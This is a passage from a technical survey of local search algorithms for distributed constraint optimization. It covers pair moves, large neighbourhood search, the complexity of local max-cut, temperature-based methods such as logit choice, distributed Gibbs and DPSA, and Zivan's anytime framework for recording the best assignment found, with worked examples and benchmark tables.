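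Both pairs form in 14% of rounds. Under SCA-2 all four agents then switch, which gives the mirror image (W,B,B,W), still at a cost of 1, so pairs can collide just as single agents can. Under MGM-2 the two pairs' gains tie, and a fixed order lets one pair move. In the version Pearce and colleagues published, a pair needs a strictly larger gain to move, so neither pair moves and both try again.

Pearce and colleagues tested MGM-2 and SCA-2 on the same 40-agent problems as MGM and DSA. MGM-2 improved more slowly at first because its rounds are longer, but it overtook MGM after about thirty exchanges in all three kinds of problem. It improved fastest with $q = 0.5$ and ended with the highest reward with $q = 0.9$. SCA-2 also fell behind DSA at first and passed it later. In the problems with penalties of 1,000, SCA-2 with $q = 0.9$ had a negative total reward for the first 65 exchanges, while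 MGM-2's total was positive throughout. Coordinating with one neighbour multiplies the combinations an agent must check by the number of values the neighbour has, so the extra computing is modest.

### No fixed group size is enough

Moves by pairs can get stuck on a path of six agents with edge weights 3, 3, 1, 3 and 3. At (B,W,B,B,W,B), only the middle edge clashes, at a cost of 1. Removing that clash without creating another requires switching agents 1, 2 and 3 together, or agents 4, 5 and 6. Any smaller group leaves the middle clash in place or creates one that costs 3. The assignment is therefore 2-optimal, and both MGM-2 and SCA-2 stop there.

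A longer path traps larger groups in the same way. If the path has $2k+2$ agents, with weight 1 on the middle edge and 3 on every other edge, only a group of at least $k+1$ agents can escape. So for every $k$, some problem has a $k$-optimal assignment that is not optimal.

Large groups are also slow to search. Among 40 agents there are 9,880 groups of three and about 3.8 million groups of six, though many are not connected. There is probably no general shortcut. *Parameterized Local Search for Max c-Cut* (2024) proves that deciding whether a two-colouring can be improved by switching at most a given number of agents is as hard as finding a clique, a set of nodes that are all linked to each other. In the proof, a clique of 5 nodes corresponds to a group of 26 agents. If cliques are as hard to find as researchers believe, no algorithm can keep the power of $n$ in its running time fixed as the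 group size grows.

Groups can also be limited by distance instead of size, so that each consists of an agent and every agent within $t$ links of it. On the six-agent path, $t = 1$ is enough because agent 2 and its neighbours are exactly the three that must switch. A longer path needs a larger $t$, and a well-connected agent has many combinations to search even at $t = 1$. An agent and its 20 neighbours, with three values each, have about ten billion.

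### Large neighbourhood search

Large neighbourhood search changes the values of many agents at once without checking every group. Fioretto, Dovier and colleagues (2017) adapted it from methods for a single computer in *Solving DCOPs with Distributed Large Neighborhood Search*. In each iteration, some agents discard their values and then choose new ones together, given the values the other agents kept.

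One version solves this smaller problem exactly with DPOP, so its messages can still become exponentially large. The tree-based version, which Hoang, Fioretto and colleagues call T-DLNS in *A Large Neighboring Search Schema for Multi-Agent Optimization*, uses smaller messages. The changing agents pick a tree from the constraints among themselves and ignore the rest of those constraints. Working from the leaves to the root, each agent sends its parent the best total its branch can reach for each of the parent's values. The agents then choose their values in order from the root back to the leaves. Each message up the tree has one entry per value of the parent, however many agents take part.

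On the six-agent path nothing has to be ignored, and an iteration frees the path whenever agents 1, 2 and 3 all change or agents 4, 5 and 6 all change. If each agent changes with probability 0.5, this happens in 15 of 64 cases, or about once every four iterations on average. The probability falls quickly as the path gets longer. On the 20-agent version, all ten agents in one half must change, which takes about 500 iterations on average.

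On networks with cycles, the ignored constraints can make the new assignment worse than the old one. The agents accept it anyway unless it breaks a hard constraint, and they record the best total found.

The agents also get an upper bound on the optimum by adding the best joint value of the tree to the best entry of every ignored constraint. In the worked example by Hoang and colleagues, four agents share five constraints worth at most 10 each, so the first bound is 50. Two constraints in the first tree are worth at most 16 together, which lowers the bound to 46, and another tree lowers it to 42. The assignments found along the way are worth 10, 32 and 38, the last of which is optimal.

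They compared T-DLNS with DSA-B and with algorithms that find 2-optimal and 3-optimal assignments. The table shows results for problems with 144 agents and no hard constraints, averaged over 50 problems per network type. A quality of 1 is the best solution any of the algorithms found. The guaranteed ratio is the algorithm's own bound on how many times better the optimum could be.

| Network and algorithm | Quality | Guaranteed ratio | Simulated time |
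|---|---|---|---|
| Random, T-DLNS | 0.94 | 1.70 | 26.2 s |
| Random, 2-optimal | 0.82 | 48.0 | 14.2 s |
| Random, 3-optimal | 0.83 | 36.3 | 17.2 s |
| Random, DSA-B | 0.97 | none | 0.7 s |
| Grid, T-DLNS | 0.96 | 1.10 | 2.9 s |
| Grid, 2-optimal | 0.92 | 48.0 | 0.8 s |
| Grid, 3-optimal | 0.93 | 36.3 | 1.1 s |
| Grid, DSA-B | 0.92 | none | 0.2 s |

DSA-B, which does not coordinate group moves, did better than every group method on the random networks and took a small fraction of the time. The advantage of T-DLNS there is its bound, which is far tighter than the $k$-optimality bound. Going from pairs to triples did not reliably help. On random networks with 64 agents, the 3-optimal algorithm scored 0.76 and the 2-optimal one 0.87. 3-optimality is a stricter condition than 2-optimality, but a search that satisfies it does not necessarily end at a better assignment.

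Group moves did help with hard constraints. Hoang and colleagues scheduled 20, 50 or 100 meetings, where meetings that shared participants could not overlap. When T-DLNS discarded the times of only the overlapping meetings, it found a valid schedule in 80%, 54% and 31% of cases. When it chose the meetings at random, it found one in 12%, 1% and 0%. The 3-optimal algorithm succeeded in 4% of the cases with 20 meetings and never with more, and the other local search algorithms never succeeded.

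### Pairs when messages are slow

An MGM-2 agent waits for its neighbours' messages five times per round, so delays add up. Rachmut, Zivan and Yeoh (2024), in *Latency-Aware 2-Opt Monotonic Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, have agents take turns instead of negotiating. In their algorithm, LAMDLS-2, agents first choose numbered colours so that no two neighbours share one. The colours determine only the order in which agents act, not their values. An agent waits until all its neighbours with lower colours have finished, then sends its tables and its neighbours' values to a neighbour whose colour is one higher. That neighbour works out the best values for the pair, and both agents switch to them. An agent without a suitable partner moves alone.

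Neighbours outside the pair keep their values while it moves, so the total cost never rises. Agents don't have to compare gains with their neighbours, because every agent gets a turn. After each pass the agents draw new random numbers and colour themselves again, so that every pair of neighbours eventually gets a chance to move together. Rachmut and colleagues use this to prove that the algorithm settles at a 2-optimal assignment.

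In tests on problems with 50 agents and message delays of up to 10,000 computing steps, LAMDLS-2 converged in fewer steps than MGM-2 in nearly every setting. On dense random problems, LAMDLS-2 with the longest delays was faster than MGM-2 with none. The final costs were about the same on three of the four problem types, and lower for LAMDLS-2 on colouring. One would expect these results if the two algorithms stop at the same kind of assignment and differ mainly in how long they take to reach it.

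### How long it takes to reach a local optimum

If all costs are whole numbers, each improving move lowers the total by at least 1, so the number of moves cannot exceed the starting cost. With 120 constraints and costs up to 100, that is at most 12,000 moves. For two-colouring with equal weights, the number of moves is at most the number of edges. Even so, *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* (2025) proves that finding several different local optima is NP-hard for two-colouring.

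The limit is useless when the costs are very large, because a 30-digit cost takes up little space in a table but allows more than $10^{29}$ moves. Computer scientists study such cases through weighted two-colouring, which they call max-cut. The two colours divide the agents into two sets, and minimising the weight of the clashing edges maximises the weight of the edges between the sets.

Finding a local optimum of max-cut is complete for the class PLS (polynomial local search). A problem belongs to PLS if a program can quickly produce a starting solution, evaluate any solution, and either find a better neighbouring solution or confirm that there is none. Complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast method for finding a local optimum of max-cut, whether or not it searches step by step, would give a fast method for every problem in PLS. Michel and Scott (2023), in *Superpolynomial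 smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, credit the proof of completeness to Schäffer and Yannakakis in 1991.

How hard it is to find a local optimum depends on how many neighbours each agent has. Poljak showed in 1995 that if no agent has more than three, every sequence of improving moves has length at most proportional to $n^2$. Elsässer and Tscheuschner (2010), in *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely*, proved that local Max-Cut is PLS-complete when agents have at most five neighbours. With at most four, the search takes exponentially long on some known networks, but whether the problem is PLS-complete is still open.

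Michel and Scott give a simple example with at most four neighbours per agent, built in layers of eight agents. When the first agent of a layer changes colour, the other seven follow one by one, and together they set off the whole sequence of the layer below three times. With $n$ layers there are $8n+4$ agents and $6 \cdot 3^n - 4$ moves. For 20 layers that is 164 agents and about 21 billion moves, with weights of up to about $2 \times 10^{19}$. Only one agent can improve at each step, so the choice of who moves makes no difference, and MGM would also need about 21 billion rounds.

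Even a path can be this slow if the agents have more values. In *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*, Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026) constructed such paths with five values per agent. Each added pair of agents makes the rest of the path run through its whole sequence of moves forwards and then backwards, and adds seven moves of its own. A path of $2n+1$ agents needs exactly $2^{n+3}-7$ improving moves from the chosen start, which is 9 moves for three agents, 8,185 for 21 and about 8.6 billion for 61. Again, there is only one improving move at each step.

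DPOP would solve the same path exactly by passing messages along it once in each direction, so the problem is easy even though local search finds it hard. When each agent has two values, any improving sequence on a path has at most quadratic length. With three or four values, some sequences are exponentially long, but it is not known whether choosing the order of moves well can always avoid them. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, found two-valued networks on which every improving sequence from some starting assignment is exponentially long. These networks are still close to a path in shape, with constraints on up to three agents.

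### Why it is usually fast anyway

These constructions depend on exact numbers. On the five-value path every move gains exactly 1, while some table entries are larger than $100^n$, so slightly different costs would probably break the sequence. Smoothed analysis makes this precise by adding a little random noise to each of the worst possible weights and estimating how long the search then takes. A parameter $\phi$ measures how concentrated the noise is, so a larger $\phi$ means less noise.

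For max-cut on any network, Chen, Guo and colleagues proved a limit of $\phi\, n^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$ moves in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (2019). This grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ but far more slowly than an exponential. The limit also holds for arbitrary tables on pairs of agents, if each agent has two values. *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) gives a fixed power, $O(\phi\, n^{7.83})$, when every agent is linked to every other. For 100 agents, $n^{7.83}$ is about $5 \times 10^{15}$, so these results explain why the search doesn't take exponentially long but don't predict how long it takes.

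The most recent improvement, Schwartzman's *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs* (2024), concerns sparse networks. It measures density by arboricity, the smallest number of cycle-free networks whose edges together make up the whole network. A star with a thousand arms has an arboricity of 1, although its centre has a thousand neighbours. If the arboricity grows somewhat more slowly than $\log n$, the expected number of moves is at most $\phi$ times a fixed power of $n$. Earlier results of this strength required that every agent have few neighbours, or that every agent be linked to every other, so they did not cover sparse networks in which a few agents have many neighbours. For arboricity proportional to $\log n$, the bound is $\phi\, n^{O(\log\log n)}$, which still improves on the bound for general networks.

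Larger groups can undo this protection. Michel and Scott built networks on which a search that may switch up to three agents at a time very likely has improving sequences of $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}$ moves, even with completely random weights and a random start. Some of these moves switch three agents where switching one of them alone would have gained more, which a sensible algorithm would not do. Whether the search is fast without such moves is an open question. For pairs on fully linked networks, the search takes at most slightly more than polynomially many moves if it never switches two agents when switching one alone would gain more. MGM-2 satisfies this condition because partners choose the best of all their combinations, including those in which only one of them changes.

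## Noise with a temperature: simulated annealing and logit choice

DSA and MGM agents cannot leave a strict local optimum, because they never knowingly accept a higher cost. On the path with weights 3, 1 and 3, the way out of (B,W,W,B) first raises the total cost from 1 to 3. Agents can make this detour without coordinating if they sometimes accept a higher cost, and a parameter called the temperature controls how often they accept one.

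The term "temperature" comes from simulated annealing, a search method for a single computer that Kirkpatrick and colleagues described in 1983. Annealing a metal means heating it and letting it cool slowly. The search likewise starts at a high temperature, where it moves almost at random, and becomes greedy as the temperature approaches zero.

### The logit rule

Under the logit rule, an agent draws its next value at random, and cheaper values are more likely. If $c_i(v, x_{-i})$ is agent $i$'s local cost for value $v$ given everyone else's values, and $T$ is the temperature, then

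$$P(i \text{ chooses } v) = \frac{e^{-c_i(v,\,x_{-i})/T}}{\sum_{v'} e^{-c_i(v',\,x_{-i})/T}}$$

At a very high temperature all values are about equally likely, while near zero the agent almost always picks a best reply. Only cost differences relative to $T$ matter, so a temperature that suits costs from 0 to 1 is practically zero for costs from 0 to 100.

In spatial adaptive play, one randomly chosen agent at a time applies this rule while the others keep their values. Chapman and colleagues take the algorithm from a 1998 book by the economist Peyton Young. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) studies the same process for games in general.

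### Where the agents spend their time

Let $x$ and $y$ be two assignments that differ only in agent $i$'s value. To go from $x$ to $y$, agent $i$ has to get the turn, which has probability $1/n$, and then draw its value in $y$. The denominator of the logit rule depends only on the other agents' values, so it is the same for the move back. Dividing one probability by the other gives

$$\frac{P(x \to y)}{P(y \to x)} = e^{-[c_i(y)-c_i(x)]/T} = e^{-[F(y)-F(x)]/T}$$

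The second step holds because $-F$ is a potential for the game. Now suppose the agents hold each assignment with probability

$$\pi(x) = \frac{e^{-F(x)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} e^{-F(y)/T}$$

Then $\pi(x)P(x \to y) = \pi(y)P(y \to x)$. As much probability flows from $x$ to $y$ as flows back, so $\pi$ stays the same from turn to turn. The agents can reach any assignment from any other and can also stay put, so their long-run distribution is $\pi$ wherever they start. Physicists call $\pi$ the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution.

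In this formula, an assignment's probability depends only on its total cost, whether or not it is an equilibrium. If $x$ costs 1 more than an optimal assignment, the agents hold it $e^{1/T}$ times less often, which is 2.7 times at $T = 1$ and 55 times at $T = 0.25$. As the temperature falls, the probability concentrates on the global optima.

The result depends on the potential being the total cost. The prisoner's dilemma has a different potential, so at low temperatures spatial adaptive play leads the players to mutual defection.

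### Leaving the trap and staying at the optimum

On the four-agent path, agent 2's local cost at (B,W,W,B) is 1 if it stays white and 3 if it turns black. When its turn comes, it picks black with probability $1/(1+e^{2/T})$, and the same holds for agent 3. The table also gives the average number of turns the agents take to get from this trap to a cost of 0, and the long-run share of time they spend at each of the two kinds of equilibrium. The average number of turns is calculated over the path's patterns of clashes.

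| Temperature | Inner agent leaves on its turn | Average turns to reach cost 0 | Long-run share at cost 0 | Long-run share in the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.269 | 14 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 28 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 198 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 11,700 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At $T = 1$ the agents escape the trap quickly, but they also leave the optimum about once every 31 turns. At $T = 0.25$ they leave the optimum only about once every 320,000 turns, but they take thousands of turns to reach it from the trap. No single temperature lets them both escape quickly and stay reliably at the optimum.

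The severity of this conflict depends on how far the cost must rise on the way out of the trap and how much worse the trap is than the optimum. On the path, these amounts are 2 and 1. In the meeting problem, with both assistants stuck at 7:00, they are 101 and 9. To hold the 1:00 meeting 98% of the time, the agents need a temperature of about 2.3. At that temperature, an agent at 7:00 has about a 1 in $10^{19}$ chance of leaving on each turn.

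Noise works better than moves by groups of fixed size on long paths, where such groups fail. Shifting the clash off the light middle edge worsens the objective by 2, however long the path is. The clash can then travel along the heavy edges by sideways moves. On the 20-agent version at low temperature, about one attempt in 18 gets the clash to the end of the path before it falls back to the middle, whereas a group move would need ten agents to change together.

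A larger problem needs a lower temperature to stay at an exact optimum. Consider a problem with 80 agents, made of 20 separate copies of the four-agent path. All 20 copies are optimal at once about 70% of the time at $T = 0.25$, but only about 0.03% of the time at $T = 1$. At each temperature, the average cost per agent is the same as for one copy.

Auletta and colleagues bound the time logit choice takes to get close to its long-run distribution. For potential games, this time is at most polynomial in the number of players and exponential in the largest difference in potential divided by $T$, and some games do take exponentially long as the temperature falls. In games where every player has one action that is best whatever the others do, the time has an upper bound that does not depend on the temperature.

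In coordination games, where neighbours want to match, the time also depends on the shape of the network. It is much shorter on a ring than on a fully connected network, because a block of agents with a new choice can grow along the ring while only the two links at its edges are mismatched.

### Cooling and distributed simulated annealing

A cooling schedule is meant to get both benefits by starting at a high temperature and lowering it. Chapman and colleagues give the appropriate schedule for the logit rule as a temperature proportional to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is time.

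The path shows why cooling must be so slow. With $T = c/\ln t$, an inner agent in the trap leaves with probability of about $t^{-2/c}$ on its turn. If $c$ is at least 2, these probabilities sum to infinity, so the agents are certain to leave eventually. If $c$ is smaller, the sum is finite and the agents may stay in the trap forever. With $c = 2$, the temperature takes about 3,000 turns to reach 0.25 and about 485 million to reach 0.1.

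The right $c$ depends on how far the cost must rise to escape the deepest trap, which no agent can work out from its own tables. The agents must also agree on the time.

Arshad and Silaghi's distributed simulated annealing (DSAN, 2004) uses much faster schedules. *Learning Optimal Temperature Region for Solving Mixed Integer Functional DCOPs* (Mahmud, Khan and colleagues, 2020) describes the algorithm. In each round, every agent draws one of its values at random and computes the improvement $\Delta$ in its local cost from switching to it. It switches with probability $\min(1, e^{\Delta/T})$, so it always accepts an improvement or a tie, and accepts a worse value less often the worse it is. It then tells its neighbours if its value has changed. If agents took turns, this rule would have the same long-run distribution as the logit rule, because the ratio of the probabilities of a move and its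 reverse is the same under both.

Arshad and Silaghi suggest setting the temperature in round $i$ to either $1/i^2$ or the maximum number of rounds divided by $i^2$. Under the first schedule, an inner agent in the trap that draws the other colour accepts it with probability 0.135 in round 1, 0.0003 in round 2 and practically never after that. With 1,000 rounds, the second schedule starts at 1,000 and falls below 1 in round 32 and below 0.25 in round 64. For the path, the temperature is useful for a few dozen rounds, and the agents search almost greedily for more than 90% of the run. Mahmud and colleagues criticise such fixed schedules for ignoring how the temperature affects the algorithm's performance.

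### When neighbours update together

The proof of the long-run distribution assumes that agents move one at a time, because it compares assignments that differ in one agent's value. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, examine what happens if all agents apply the logit rule in every round. In their first example, two players earn more if they make the same choice, and they gain equally whichever choice they match on. At any temperature, all four combinations of choices occur equally often in the long run, so the players mismatch half the time.

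At low temperatures, two players who match will both stay, while two who mismatch will both switch and so mismatch again. The two patterns last equally long, and lowering the temperature only makes the players less likely to deviate from either one.

Auletta and colleagues also find a formula for the long-run distribution in any network of two-player potential games. For a DCOP it simplifies to

$$\pi(x) \propto \prod_i \sum_{v} e^{-c_i(v,\,x_{-i})/T}$$

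The cost of $x$ itself does not appear, so an assignment has a high probability if its agents have low-cost replies to it, even if its own cost is high. On the four-agent path at $T = 0.25$, the agents hold an optimal colouring 48% of the time, and for another 48% they all have the same colour, which has cost 7. The average cost is 3.5 at every temperature, the same as for a random colouring.

They also prove that some averages are the same whether agents update together or in turn, as long as the network splits into two sides with links only between them. These include the average number of agents choosing a given value, but not the average total cost, which depends on pairs of neighbours.

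Agents that share no constraint can safely update in the same round, because neither agent's probabilities depend on the other's value. The proof therefore allows at most one agent in each neighbourhood to move per round, and the choice of agent must not depend on the current costs. Letting the agent with the largest gain move, as MGM does, would change the ratio between the probabilities of a move and its reverse. DSAN, as Mahmud and colleagues describe it, lets neighbours switch in the same round, so the long-run result does not cover it, although collisions are rarer because its agents often reject the values they draw.

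### The graph-colouring benchmarks of 2008 and 2011

Chapman, Rogers and Jennings tested spatial adaptive play against other local algorithms in two studies. The first used 60 random graphs, each with 80 agents who had three neighbours on average. Twenty graphs could be coloured with three colours, 20 with four and 20 with five, and the agents were given that number of colours. Each algorithm ran 50 times on each graph, for 80 cycles per run.

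In the second study, Chapman and colleagues ran each algorithm for 100 cycles on 60 graphs with 40 agents and 60 with 80. The agents had only three colours on every graph, so many of these problems had no perfect colouring.

They also built a greedy version of spatial adaptive play, in which one random agent at a time picks its best reply. Comparing it with the original shows what the noise adds. The table shows results for 80 agents. Quality is the final reward as a share of the optimal reward, where each edge whose endpoints have different colours earns 1. The last two columns are from the second study.

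| Algorithm | Quality, 2008 | Optimal at the end, 2008 | Quality, 2011 | Optimal at the end, 2011 | Cycles to first equilibrium | Messages per agent per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial adaptive play | 0.992 | 37% | 0.991 | 25% | 16.1 | 1.32 |
| Greedy version | 0.990 | 69% | 0.983 | 12% | 3.8 | 0.94 |
| DSA, $p = 0.4$ | 0.984 | 19% | 0.978 | 6% | 17.2 | 0.09 |
| MGM | 0.971 | 42% | 0.937 | 0% | 58.3 | 1.47 |

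Spatial adaptive play had the best final quality in both studies. In the first, it overtook the greedy version only near the end of the run. In longer runs it kept improving while the greedy version stayed level, as expected if the greedy agents were stuck at equilibria.

The greedy version ended at an optimum far more often than the noisy version in 2008, but only half as often in 2011. This is probably because the 2008 problems were easier, since the agents always had enough colours. Greedy agents kept a perfect colouring once they reached it, whereas noisy agents went on disturbing theirs. With only three colours, greedy agents got stuck more often, so the noise helped.

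In the second study, spatial adaptive play ended at an optimum in 50% of runs with 40 agents and 25% with 80. Chapman and colleagues attribute the drop to random moves being more likely to disturb an optimal colouring on a larger graph. The same drop would occur if the 80 agents were two separate groups of 40, each succeeding half the time. The final quality hardly changed, from 0.993 with 40 agents to 0.991 with 80.

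Noise also makes agents send more messages. Agents using spatial adaptive play keep changing their values after finding a good colouring, which is partly why they sent about 15 times as many messages per cycle as DSA agents in 2011 experiments.

Speeds per cycle are not directly comparable, because one cycle of spatial adaptive play gives as many turns as there are agents, while DSA with $p = 0.4$ gives agents only 40% as many chances to move. When Chapman and colleagues corrected for this, the greedy version stayed slightly ahead of DSA with 40 agents (0.968 against 0.963), but DSA was ahead with 80 (0.962 against 0.957).

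Counting moves this way still favours taking turns. If 80 agents act one after another, 16 cycles take nearly 1,300 steps, while DSA agents complete 17 cycles in 17 rounds. Letting agents who are not neighbours act simultaneously would save most of this time.

Chapman and colleagues also added noise to fictitious play, in which agents respond to how often each neighbour has chosen each value. With 40 agents, the logit rule raised final quality from 0.952 to 0.959, but agents took 33 cycles instead of 9 to reach an equilibrium. Even with the logit rule, fictitious play is only guaranteed to reach some equilibrium. The proof for spatial adaptive play does not apply, because it relies on agents responding to their neighbours' current values.

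### Distributed Gibbs

Gibbs sampling, introduced in 1984, draws samples from a complicated joint distribution by redrawing one variable at a time, given the current values of the others. If the probability of an assignment is proportional to $e^{-F(x)}$, each redraw follows the logit rule with $T = 1$. *Distributed Gibbs* (Nguyen, Yeoh and Lau, 2013) turned this into a DCOP algorithm, and the longer *Distributed Gibbs* article (Nguyen, Yeoh and colleagues, 2019) gives two versions.

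Both start by arranging the agents in a tree in which any two neighbours are on the same branch. In the sequential version, agents draw their values from the root downwards, and separate branches work in parallel. Each agent then passes the change in its local cost up the tree. The root uses these changes to detect when the group has found its best assignment so far.

In the parallel version, each agent takes the lowest number that none of its neighbours higher up the tree has taken. Agents with the same number share no constraint, so they draw in the same round, and the groups take turns. This meets the proof's condition that only one agent per neighbourhood moves at a time. The printed turn-taking formula never reaches the agents with the highest number, although the surrounding text makes clear that they should get a turn, so implementers should check it.

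Nguyen and colleagues prove that the probability of having found an optimum approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. They take the lowest probability with which each agent could ever draw its value in the optimum, and multiply these to get a minimum chance of success per round. On the four-agent path this is about 1 in 1.4 million, so the theorem guarantees an even chance of success only after about 950,000 rounds.

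The theorem also holds for agents that choose colours at random, which would find one of the path's two optima with probability 1 in 8 per round, so it doesn't show that the logit rule helps. It also concerns only reaching the optimum at some point, not staying there.

The experiments test this more directly by including a version that draws values uniformly. On random colouring problems with fewer than 30 agents and rewards of up to 10 per constraint, parallel Gibbs found better solutions than sequential Gibbs, and both generally beat MGM. The uniform version did about as well as MGM, which makes MGM a weak comparison on such small problems. MGM stops at its first local optimum, while the others keep sampling and record their best result. Parallel Gibbs also needed at least five times as much memory as sequential Gibbs.

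### Learning the temperature

The effect of a fixed temperature of 1 depends on the units of the costs. In distributed parallel simulated annealing (DPSA), an algorithm by Mahmud and colleagues, the agents find a suitable temperature range themselves. Each agent runs several copies of the problem at once, with each copy at its own constant temperature. After a short run, the agents compare the best cost found in each copy and move the range towards the temperatures that gave the best costs.

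In the paper's example, the temperature range starts as 0.1 to 100, with ten copies spread evenly across it. The best three are at about 22, 33 and 44. Moving each end of the range 40% of the way towards the interval these span gives a new range of 8.9 to 77.8. After up to 12 steps, the agents start again from the best assignment found, and all the copies cool steadily from the top of the learned range to the bottom.

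They tested DPSA with 16 copies on random problems with ten values per agent and costs from 1 to 100. Every algorithm ran for 500 milliseconds, 50 times on each of 50 problems. The table shows average costs. Density is the share of agent pairs that have a constraint.

| Algorithm | 25 agents, density 0.1 | 75 agents, density 0.1 | 75 agents, density 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA-C, $p = 0.8$ | 432 | 7,089 | 65,519 |
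| MGM-2 | 352 | 6,962 | 65,988 |
| Parallel Gibbs | 398 | 7,178 | 65,650 |
| DSAN | 408 | 7,224 | 66,085 |
| DPSA | 268 | 6,276 | 63,998 |

On the smallest problems, DPSA came within 6% of the optimum, which averaged 253. DSAN and parallel Gibbs did no better than DSA-C on the larger problems, even though they accept worse moves. If parallel Gibbs used unscaled costs, its temperature of 1 would make a move that raises the cost by 10 about 22,000 times less likely than keeping the current value, so its search would have been almost greedy.

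Mahmud and colleagues attribute DPSA's lead over DSAN to the time it spends near the best temperature. Some of the lead may come from running 16 copies and restarting from the best result, which DSAN does not do. The copies also make each message about 16 times as long, and the agents need a tree to add up each copy's total cost.

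## Keeping the best assignment and restarting, from 2008

Noisy agents leave good assignments as well as bad ones. A program on one computer can store the best assignment it visits, but the agents cannot, because none of them knows the total cost. Before 2008, researchers judged distributed algorithms by the assignment the agents held at the end of the run. Zivan and colleagues point out that this favoured DSA and MGM, which explore little, over breakout.

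An agent's local cost is a poor guide to the total cost. Some agents may have a high local cost in the best assignment, and an assignment that gives one agent a low local cost may have a high total. On the four-agent path with weights 3, 1 and 3, agent 1's local cost is 0 in half of all assignments, and the total cost of those assignments can be 0, 1, 3 or 4.

### Adding up costs along a tree

Zivan (2008), in *Anytime Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, proposed a framework that any algorithm with synchronous rounds can use. The term "anytime" means that the reported solution never gets worse if the agents search for longer. The framework works as follows:

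1. Before the search, the agents build a breadth-first tree. One agent, the root, sends the number 0 to its neighbours. An agent that receives a number $j$ lower than its own takes $j+1$ as its number and the sender as its parent, then passes its new number on. Every agent ends up linked to the root by a shortest route.
2. During the search, each leaf of the tree adds its local cost to the next message it sends its parent. A parent waits for all its children's costs for the same step, adds its own cost for that step, and passes the sum up.
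3. If the tree has height $h$, the root has the sum for step $i$ after $h$ more steps. If this is the lowest so far, the root sends the number $i$ down the tree.
4. An agent that receives $i$ looks up the value it held in step $i$ and stores it as its best value. At the end, all agents switch to their stored values.

The root's sum of local costs is twice the total cost, but this does not change the ranking of the steps.

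In the worked example, agent 1 is the root, agents 2 and 3 are its children, and agents 4 and 5 are the children of agent 2. At step $i+1$, agent 2 has a sum of 8 for its branch. At step $i+2$, the root has the total, 15, which is a new best. Notice of the new best reaches agents 2 and 3 at step $i+3$, and agents 4 and 5 at step $i+4$.

The agents need $m + 2h$ steps to report the best of $m$ steps, because the last costs take $h$ steps to reach the root and the last announcement takes $h$ steps to come back. Building the tree takes another $2h$ steps. Each agent remembers its values for at most the last $2h$ steps, so memory grows linearly with the tree's height. The 2014 text is correct, but the pseudocode printed with it has the root store the number of the current step instead of the step whose cost it has just added up, which was $h$ steps earlier.

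The framework adds no messages when agents already send their values to their neighbours in every step, because they can include the additional number or two in those messages. It does add messages to a version of DSA whose agents communicate only when they change their values.

The tree is short in most networks. Zivan and colleagues generated 10,000 random networks of 120 agents at each of 20 densities. When each pair of agents had a 10% chance of sharing a constraint, the tallest tree had an average height of 3.0, so the framework added about six steps to a run. The average peaked just below 12 on much sparser networks. Complete algorithms such as DPOP need a tree in which any two neighbours are on the same branch. Such trees, built by depth-first search, had an average height of more than 83 at a density of 4%. But on a chain of agents, even a breadth-first tree has a height of at least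 half the chain's length.

The agents also keep most of their privacy, because a parent receives only summed costs. It learns a child's individual cost only if that child is a leaf.

### What exploration is worth with a record

Zivan tested the framework on meeting scheduling, with 20 agents, 20 meetings of five participants each, and 12 time slots. The agents used a version of DSA that sometimes made moves that raised their costs. Zivan reports utilities, with a maximum of 25,000, and the table gives the shortfall from that maximum as a cost, averaged over 50 problems with 20 runs of 1,000 steps each.

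| Exploration probability | Cost of the final assignment | Cost of the best assignment visited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,613 | 6,613 |
| 0.0001 | 6,619 | 6,477 |
| 0.0005 | 6,804 | 6,149 |
| 0.001 | 7,328 | 6,084 |
| 0.005 | 11,830 | 7,358 |

Exploration only made the final assignment worse. When the agents recorded the best assignment, exploring with a probability of 0.001 reduced the cost by 8%. At 0.005, they explored so much that even the best assignment they visited was worse than the one they found without exploring.

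Recording the best assignment also changes which temperature is best for noisy agents. On the four-agent path, they now need to reach the optimum only once, so a temperature of 1 beats 0.25, at which they take far longer to get there. This works less well on large problems. With 20 separate copies of the path, the root has to wait until all 20 are optimal at once, which is very rare at a temperature of 1.

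### The heuristics of 2014

The framework let agents explore much more without losing the best assignment they had found. Zivan and colleagues designed several ways to do this, most of which alternate between greedy search and short periods of exploration.

DSA-PPIRA (for "periodic probability increase and random assignments") starts from DSA-C with a move probability of 0.4. In one version, the probability rises to 0.8 for five steps at a time, at intervals of 15 steps, and all agents pick new random values every 35 steps. In the other, it rises to 0.9 at intervals of 8 steps, and the agents pick new random values every 50 steps. A higher probability makes neighbours more likely to move at the same time, which normally ruins a solution, but a short burst of these collisions moves the agents to a new assignment.

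DSA-SDP (for "slope-dependent probability") makes the probability depend on how much an agent's cost would change. Let $c$ be its current local cost, $c'$ the cost of its best alternative, and $s = |c - c'|/c$ the relative change. If the alternative is cheaper, the agent switches with probability

$$p = 0.6 + \min(0.15,\ s)$$

If it is not cheaper, the agent considers it only every 40 steps, and switches with probability

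$$q = \max(0.4,\ 0.8 - s) \ \text{ if } s \le 1, \qquad q = 0 \ \text{ if } s > 1$$

An agent makes a sideways move with probability 0.8, accepts with probability 0.4 a move that would raise its cost by between 40% and 100%, and never accepts a move that would more than double its cost.

This limit keeps DSA-SDP in the trap on the path with weights 3, 1 and 3. At (B,W,W,B), switching would raise the cost of agents 2 and 3 from 1 to 3 and of agents 1 and 4 from 0 to 3, so no agent ever moves. The limit matters less when every agent has many neighbours and its cost is always above zero, because the second-best value then seldom has twice the cost of the best.

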